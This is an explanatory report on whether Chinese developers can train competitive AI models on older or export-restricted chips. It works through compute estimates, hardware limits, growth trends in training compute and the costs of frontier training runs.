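# Can China train competitive AI models on older chips? Compute, cost and who can reach the frontier

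## What the question means and the terms needed to answer it

Companies build today's large AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and most of them prefer chips designed by the American firm Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China. Chinese developers have continued to train models, using earlier Nvidia chips, machines rented abroad, and chips that Chinese firms make with an older manufacturing process. Engineers and policy analysts disagree about how competitive the resulting models can be.

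Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that advanced chips merely reduce the cost of AI, which China can bring down in other ways. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, takes a similar line, at least in the unfriendly summary given in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*: China has plenty of energy and can make up for worse chips with more of them. (Huang would also like to sell chips to China.)

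The opposing view is that the extra chips do not exist. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calculates a country's total computing power by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips, and finds China short on both. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, take a middle position. They think Chinese developers can train frontier models on weaker hardware, but at a cost high enough to leave China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

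Disagreement over whether China can train competitive AI models on older chips is partly about facts and partly due to the vague words "older" and "competitive". In this report, a frontier model is one at or near the best general capability available at a given date. It is a kind of foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks.

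### Which chips are "older", and what counts as "competitive"

Older hardware can mean Nvidia chips that are less capable than the company's current best. Some are earlier products, such as the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022. Nvidia deliberately weakened others, such as the H800 and the H20, to stay under American export limits.

"Older chips" can also mean Chinese chips, especially Huawei's Ascend series. Their designs may be recent, but Chinese factories make them with a 7-nanometre-class process, which the leading manufacturers have moved beyond. McGuire points out that the last Nvidia chip to use that process was the A100.

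| Chip | Year | Peak speed at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3.2 |

These are paper specifications from Blablová and Rahman's comparison, and real workloads get less out of every chip on the list.

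Evidence about one kind of older chip does not carry over to the other. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on weakened Nvidia chips (H800s), using Nvidia's mature software. That is weak evidence that the same run would have worked on Ascend chips, because developers often describe the Ascend software as unstable and poorly documented. China also cannot make more H800s, whereas Huawei's output can grow if Chinese factories improve. Rented machines abroad may fall outside both meanings, because some of them hold Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips (the B200's generation), and a Chinese model trained on those is not evidence about older hardware.

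"Competitive" is harder to define. In the strictest sense, a competitive model matches the best in the world when it is released. Chinese developers were not meeting that standard in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This is only one index, and the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

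A looser reading of "competitive" allows for a delay. Capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the lag has been around six months "for some time", and Tom's Hardware says it could grow to nine. Whether a model six months behind is competitive depends on who is judging, since a company buying customer-service software would hardly notice the delay but a government worried about cyberattacks might.

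A model can also compete for users, and it can win them without being near the frontier. Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China’s AI capabilities* suggests that most businesses do not need the most capable system, so good, cheap products could determine who dominates the market. Older chips may be adequate for such products.

People often confuse these readings. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that Americans keep describing China as "catching up" even though evaluations over the past year consistently show its models behind. Qian's explanation is that they also count other supposed advantages that have little to do with frontier capability.

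### How a training run uses compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts what comes next. The training software measures the prediction error and works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Repeating these small corrections over trillions of tokens produces the finished model.

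Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, is a chip's speed in operations per second.

A simple rule gives the total. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which finds the corrections, costs about twice as much, so 4 more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out this reasoning, and researchers now use the result as a standard approximation:

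training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's active parameters are the ones a given token passes through. The term is needed because a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the research group fills its database of models, counts only active experts.

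DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient case because its developer published the inputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every parameter had been active, training on the same text would have required about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 18 times as much. A model's total parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to how much hardware it needed.

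Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats the rule's answer as an order-of-magnitude estimate and notes that the rule leaves out several kinds of work, including the attention calculations by which a model relates tokens to one another. The rule also requires a token count, which many developers don't disclose. When the count is unavailable, Epoch AI instead multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed, and a guess at the fraction of that speed the run achieved.

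The rule usually describes pre-training, the large first run on broad data that gives a model its basic abilities. Post-training then tunes the model for particular tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the better ones. Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. That total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

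Developers can also shorten the work by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution associates distillation mainly with post-training, but expects limits on remote computing to hinder the big pre-training runs.

### From one chip to a cluster

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits that do more work for the same energy, although the name no longer matches any one measurement on the chip. A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50% at 7 nm for SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's chips, against 90% for Taiwan's TSMC.

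High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor. Its bandwidth limits how quickly parameters can reach the circuits that use them, so even fast circuits sit idle if the memory is too slow. A country with enough processors can still be short of finished AI chips if it lacks HBM.

Interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips. It usually has two tiers, a faster one within each server and a slower one between servers. In DeepSeek's cluster, the eight chips in each server exchanged data at 160 gigabytes per second, while data moved between servers at 50 gigabytes per second. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic within a server.

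American export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP at 16 bits is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. TPP does not include memory or interconnect performance.

Utilisation, or model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run uses for the model's own arithmetic. No run reaches 100%, because chips spend some of their time waiting for memory, other chips or repairs. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs.

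A utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which theoretical peak it uses, as a rough calculation for DeepSeek-V3 shows. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each H800 delivered about 340 trillion useful FLOP/s. That is about 35% of the 16-bit peak of the H100, the full-strength chip of the same generation. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in a less precise 8-bit format, which has twice the theoretical peak, and measured against that peak, utilisation was about 17%.

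Training needs many chips because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 54 days on 2,048 H800s and would have taken about 300 years on one. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts the model's parameters at about 1,250 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one copy takes sixteen chips. Training also needs memory for the corrections to the parameters and other working data.

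These chips cannot work independently, either. For most of the run, each update to DeepSeek-V3 drew on some 63 million tokens spread across the whole cluster. The chips had to combine their results before the next update could begin, roughly every twenty seconds for almost two months. A slow link or a broken server holds up all the other chips, so a thousand chips in one well-connected data center are more useful for training than the same thousand spread across ten cities.

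Serving users is less demanding than training. The model no longer changes, so the chips have no corrections to share, and a company can run many copies in separate places. DeepSeek's report describes a minimum of 32 chips for processing users' prompts and 320 for generating replies, with each group handling many requests at once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a DeepSeek setup that needs only 144 chips to generate replies. Serving also depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, and Cunningham finds Huawei's chips more competitive for serving than for training.

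A model that needs fewer chips per copy can still need many in total, so a developer can have enough hardware to train a good model but too little to sell it widely. When Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, users found it painfully slow, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* attributes the slowness to the chip shortage.

### What the answer depends on

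This report relies mainly on three quantities: the cost of a FLOP, the number of chips a developer can obtain, and the FLOP needed to reach a given capability.

Cost per FLOP starts with price-performance, the peak FLOP/s per dollar of chip price. The actual cost also depends on utilisation, electricity and how long the chip stays useful. If cost per FLOP were the only obstacle, a rich enough company or state could overcome it by spending more.

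Chip supply is a separate limit from money, because a developer cannot buy chips that nobody will sell or make. Suppose DeepSeek had wanted to pre-train V3 on Ascend 910Bs. At the 16-bit peak in the table, and with the 30% utilisation that Cunningham assumes for a large Ascend run, finishing in the same 54 days would take about 6,200 chips instead of 2,048. With only 2,048, the run would last about five and a half months. This ignores breakdowns and the 910B's other weaknesses, so the run would probably need even more chips or time. Still, it seems a developer could make up the shortfall on a run of this size by buying more chips or waiting longer. A run a hundred times larger would need 620,000 of these chips to finish in the same time, and McGuire's high-end estimate of Huawei's total AI chip output in 2025 is 800,000.

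The third quantity falls over time because researchers find better model designs and training methods, which let them reach the same capability with less compute each year. This trend is known as algorithmic efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though their 90% interval is wide, from around 2 to 22 months.

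How much efficiency helps depends on what "competitive" means. Given time, more efficient methods let a developer with old chips reach any fixed level of capability. But American developers can use better methods too, and they have more chips to use them on. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, concludes that progress in algorithms could defeat export controls meant to keep China from ever reaching certain capabilities, even if the same controls keep China behind.

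## How much compute frontier models have needed over time

The largest known training run of 2025 used roughly 1,700 times as much compute as the largest of 2020. A developer with a fixed stock of older chips therefore falls further behind the frontier every year, even if the chips work perfectly. If the compute needed triples each year, it rises 27-fold in three years. If it grows 5 times a year, it rises 125-fold over the same period. Growth rates published since 2018 range from under 1.5 to over 11 times a year, mostly because researchers looked at different models.

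### Measuring the growth

The first widely cited figure came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. The analysis included only 15 systems, and the last, AlphaGo Zero, was an extreme case. According to the criteria quoted by AI Impacts, each system had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and come with enough information for an estimate.

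In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Growth therefore looks very fast if AlphaGo Zero is the last model counted and very slow if it is the first.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) measures the growth in training compute across 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, close to Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Then deep learning took off and the doubling time fell to around six months. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, beginning with AlphaGo. These models used at least 100 times as much compute as the ordinary trend would suggest, and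 compute within the group doubled about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed about the growth rate because they had few models and fitted one line through both groups.

The division into two groups is partly subjective, because the researchers first picked out the large models by intuition and justified the choice with a statistical threshold afterwards. The large group had only 16 models, and its doubling time could plausibly be anything from 8 to 17 months.

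In 2024 Epoch AI, which maintains an enlarged version of the same dataset, switched to a simpler definition of a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. On this definition, compute grew 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, and 4.2 times a year after 2018. Compute for language models grew faster at first, at 9.5 times a year from 2017, because they started small. It slowed to about 5 times a year once they caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. It left out two AlphaGo programs, whose compute went mostly into simulating games. Including them lowers the recent frontier rate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

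Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has the latest figure. It estimates that the compute used to train the five largest language models at any time has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

| Study | Models chosen | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 15 well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2018 | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov (2021) | The same list plus seven later models | 2018–2020 | under 1.5× |
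| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Top ten at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Top five language models | since 2020 | 5× |

The first four growth rates are converted from doubling times. The last two rows are the most relevant to a developer trying to reach the frontier today, and they agree fairly well, but they describe past growth. Epoch AI tested what someone in 2020 would have projected using only data from before GPT-3. The two obvious trends gave growth of 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, and their projections for 2023 would have differed by a factor of about eight.

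### Estimates for individual models

The growth rates rest on estimates for individual models, some of them shaky.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Published model size and token count |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports of hardware and duration |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate |
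| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate |

Epoch AI labels each of its compute estimates by how far off it might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30, in either direction. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative. Taken literally, this means the true figure could be anywhere from 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice GPT-3's total, to 6 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4's. The extremes seem unlikely, but GPT-4's exact figure is too uncertain to base an argument on. The long-run trend is more reliable, because errors in the estimates for individual models partly cancel out.

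The compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 4 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run for which Epoch AI had a figure. Growth may have slowed, or companies may just have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute they use.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the obvious candidate for a larger run. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called it its largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that these were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. OpenAI has not given a FLOP figure, and there seems to be no outside estimate for Astra or any other closed model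 of 2026.

A rough estimate of Astra's training compute assumes 100,000 chips with the B200's 16-bit peak speed, utilisation of 30% to 50%, and a run of three to six months. This gives between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly one to four times Grok 4's level. The duration is a guess, and using 8-bit arithmetic could double the result. If training compute had grown 5 times a year since Grok 4, a run in September 2026 would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra may therefore be below the trend, but the inputs are too weak to show a slowdown.

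### Where the growth came from

A training run can use more compute if it has more chips, has faster chips, or lasts longer. Epoch AI estimated that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5, and the speed of each chip by 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation improved slightly too, perhaps by 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

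Chips have become faster partly by using less precise arithmetic, since they can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. Models trained before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, whereas DeepSeek-V3 mostly used 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so some of the historical growth in its compute totals comes from the shift to less precise operations.

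A developer whose chips never get faster loses one of the three sources of growth. To keep up with a frontier growing 4.2 times a year, it would have to increase its number of chips about 2.7-fold annually, compared with 1.7-fold for its rivals. If it added chips only as fast as they did, its runs would still grow 2.6 times a year, but it would fall further behind each year.

Longer runs can make up some of the difference. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 54 days, and the same cluster running for nine months could do five times as much work. That gain is available only once, however, because Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a very long run would get a stronger model by starting later with better ones. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027,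 with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, the leading developers would also need more and better chips to keep increasing their training compute.

### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The compute figures for both models are uncertain.

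Epoch AI attributes this to post-training having become a much better use of compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, and found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, while adding far less to the total. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new techniques it could reach the same performance with about 10 units for pre-training and 1 for post-training, or roughly 90% less compute in total. The estimate comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

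OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were already better than OpenAI's at coding.

The saving was also temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and tripling it after that would also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run is consistent with that.

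One reason the GPT-5 episode makes extrapolation harder is that training compute has become difficult to define. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. The same problem affects any model trained by distillation, including Chinese models that learn from American ones.

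The largest models are not always the best. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of them, and according to Willison (2025), Anthropic said it would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and did not clearly beat rivals' best models.

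A Chinese developer aiming to match a typical state-of-the-art model of early 2025 had a much smaller compute gap to close than one aiming to match the largest models. Grok 4 used about 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. A typical model, at three times GPT-4's compute, would have used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times DeepSeek-V3's total.

But all these figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's. Finding ways to train a good model with less compute takes a lot of compute, and a developer short of chips may have to wait for others to find them.

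### Chinese models compared with the rest

Epoch AI has compared the ten largest Chinese language models at any given time with the ten largest from elsewhere. From late 2021 to January 2025, when the data end, training compute grew 2.9 times a year in the Chinese group and 4.8 times a year in the other. At their own rate, Chinese developers would have needed about two more years to reach the level the others had reached by then, which implies a gap of roughly eightfold.

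The Chinese trend is slower in every version of the analysis, but the difference varies. Comparing only the largest model in each group gives growth of 3.1 times a year for China, against 4.2. A different statistical fit, which Epoch AI narrowly rejected, gives 3.5 against 4.3. Extending the main estimate to mid-2028 widens the eightfold gap to about 50-fold, while the alternative fit gives only about 13-fold. Epoch AI warns that it may have missed some Chinese models, but doubts that it missed many of the largest.

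American export controls may well have contributed to the slower growth, but in Epoch AI's preferred fit the current Chinese trend begins in October 2021, a year before the first controls.

The comparison does not extend to 2026, and the few later figures are a poor substitute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 30 billion active parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the standard rule gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is no more than DeepSeek-V3 used seven months earlier, and less than a hundredth of the total for Grok 4, which came out the same month as Kimi K2. Kimi K2 may not have been the largest Chinese training run of the year, so its total is weak evidence about the Chinese frontier as a whole, but it does show that a leading Chinese developer could release a prominent model without using more training compute than DeepSeek-V3.

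eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put American labs' computing resources at 10 to 100 times those of Chinese labs. His estimate covers all of a lab's computing resources, including the chips it uses for experiments and for serving customers. The range is too wide to show whether the gap in compute for training runs has grown since January 2025, but it doesn't suggest that the gap has closed.

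### What the growth rates imply for 2028

Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, constant growth gives the following sizes for the largest run:

| Growth per year | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 4× | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 5× | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ |

The largest data centers offer a rough test of these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest one now operating, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on a single training run for nine months at 35% utilisation, it would deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is close to the mid-2028 figure for growth of 3 times a year. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The same calculation gives 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, near the figure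 for 4 times a year. A run matching the figure for 5 times a year would need about two Hyperions. A company could try to spread the run over several sites or make more use of 8-bit arithmetic, but that figure looks hard to reach by mid-2028.

For the leading labs, total chip production is a more serious limit than money. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times a year at OpenAI, and each dollar buys more computation over time. That spending also covers serving customers, so training may grow more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. The leading labs have outpaced that so far by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and from about a quarter, their share can double only twice. Epoch AI expects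 that within a few years the labs' growth could depend much more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

It therefore seems more reasonable to assume growth of 3 or 4 times a year for 2028 than 5. Even at the slowest growth rate in the table, a nine-month run of 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 30% utilisation would need about 5 million Ascend 910Bs, more than six times McGuire's high-end estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. It would need half as many 910Cs if they performed as well as their specifications suggest.

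## What a training run costs and why the bill grows

OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $2 million to train in 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The cost rose 250-fold because Grok 4 used roughly 1,600 times as much compute, even though computation had become much cheaper.

The cost of a run is the time the chips need, multiplied by the price of that time:

run cost ≈ training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) × cost per chip-second

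Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 396 trillion. The run takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. If utilisation fell to 20%, the bill would double. Switching to another chip changes the peak speed, the utilisation and the hourly price, so a slower chip doesn't necessarily cost more per FLOP.

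### What goes into the price of a chip-hour

A developer that rents its chips can read the hourly price off an invoice, but the hourly price of chips it owns has to be calculated. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, did this for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 of them purchase prices and 90 rental rates.

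BLOOM, an open multilingual language model from 2022, is a good example because its developers reported the inputs. They used 1.16 million chip-hours on a cluster of 384 A100s. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the chip. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020.
2. Add the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory and the seller's markup. Cottier and colleagues compared the price of Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server with the price of eight single chips and got a factor of 1.66. That brings the cost per chip to about $25,000.
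3. Add the network between servers, which they assume is 19% of the cluster's total price. The cost per chip is now about $31,000.
4. Subtract the value the chip lost before training began. They assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more for the same money. If the A100 had been available for a year and a half by then, about $19,000 was left.
5. Charge the run for the value lost while it lasted. BLOOM's chip-hours add up to 133 chip-years, and the formula charges 32% of the starting value for each. (It's a linear approximation, which is why the rate is a little above 28%.) The result is about $0.8 million.
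6. Add electricity. This is the server's rated power, times the share of it that training draws (75% for Nvidia chips), times 1.1 to 1.25 for cooling and power distribution, times the number of hours and the local price.

Electricity makes little difference to BLOOM's total, and Cottier and colleagues also arrive at about $0.8 million.

The depreciation rate in step 4 assumes the owner can replace old chips with better ones. Where export controls prevent that, old chips should hold their value for longer, so the formula would overstate a Chinese owner's depreciation costs. The effect on the total is small, however. When Cottier and colleagues varied the annual rate from about 21% to 34%, their cost estimates changed by up to 15% on average.

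Across their models, the AI chips account for 44% of the cost of a final run on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17%, and electricity for 9%. Even free electricity would have cut the average bill by less than a tenth, so the plentiful energy Huang says China has would do little to lower the cost. Electricity was also a small share of the cost of Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 310 gigawatt-hours at $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or $25 million to $62 million out of a total of $490 million. Abundant power may still affect how many chips a country can run at once, and less efficient chips need more of it.

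These estimates cover only the final training run. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development effort, including staff. They assumed that total compute, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Counting this extra compute raises GPT-4's hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million.

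Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors named on each paper by the share of their time they probably spent on the model, and then by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year. Staff made up 29–49% of the development cost, hardware 47–64%, and energy 2–6%. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, and Cottier and colleagues suspect it is too high. The share of cost that goes to staff at American companies may be a poor guide to the share at a Chinese one.

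The model leaves out data center buildings, training data, maintenance and interest on loans. The buildings are a significant omission. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front, and servers make up only 60% of the cost of owning and running one.

### One run, three prices

The cost of a training run can be measured in three ways, which can give very different figures. Amortised cost, as used here, is the part of the cluster's purchase price that the run uses up, plus electricity. Rental cost is what a cloud company would charge for the chip-hours. Acquisition cost is the full price of buying the cluster.

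| How to price BLOOM's final run | Cost |
|---|---|
| Amortised, with electricity | $0.8 million |
| Cloud rental | $2.0 million |
| Acquisition of 384 A100s, with servers and network | about $12 million |

The amortised and rental figures are from Cottier and colleagues, and the acquisition figure is 384 times the $31,000 worked out above.

The difference is larger in absolute terms for GPT-4, for which Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and an acquisition cost of $800 million. A company with $40 million to spend could train GPT-4 only if somebody would rent it the chips. Amortised cost is a suitable measure for a company that will use its cluster for other work after the run, while acquisition cost better measures how hard it is to enter the field.

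Cottier and colleagues estimate that their amortised costs could be too high or too low by a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia-type chips, and by a factor of five for those trained on Google's own chips, the TPUs. They could check their estimates against real spending for only two models. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy, and the same share of its roughly $3 million budget would be about $1.2 million, which falls between the amortised and rental estimates. Meta's training log implies that OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, more than both the rental estimate of $1.5 million and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million.

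Cost estimates based on rental prices are on average about twice as high as amortised ones, but the two can match. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours first from rents of around $2 an hour and then from depreciation and power, and got $490 million both times.

### How fast the bill has grown

In the latest version of the paper by Cottier and colleagues, the amortised cost of frontier runs has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, it doubles about every nine months. Their original summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, gave the same rate from up to 45 models, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Using rental prices or acquisition costs instead gives 2.5 times a year, and leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the rate to 3.0.

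Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They noted that costs could reach that level sooner, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that companies would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024.

No training run in Epoch AI's cost data has reached a billion dollars. The most expensive 2024 model is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million, but the data covers only models with enough public information for an estimate, and Amodei may have had others in mind. The most expensive model overall is Grok 4, at $500 million, which is above the trend from GPT-4 of about $300 million by July 2025. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4, they would have reached a billion dollars in spring 2026.

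The data do not show whether that happened, because Epoch AI lists no cost for any 2026 model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database month by month, and in July 2026 it was still in the hundreds of millions. But so few recent runs have been disclosed that this is weak evidence that nobody has spent more.

GPT-6 Astra may have cost that much. The rough estimate in the previous section put its training compute at one to four times Grok 4's. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that would cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion, or $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion after allowing for a year of improvement in chip prices. The forecast looks reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it yet.

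*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national AI capability, gives a faster growth rate for training costs of 3.5 times a year since 2020, citing Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The November 2026 edition of *Trends in AI* does include that rate, but without a start date, interval or method. Epoch AI uses 2020 as the start date for its compute growth figure, although an earlier edition may have been more specific about cost. Epoch AI also still publishes the rate of 2.4 times a year alongside its table of individual models.

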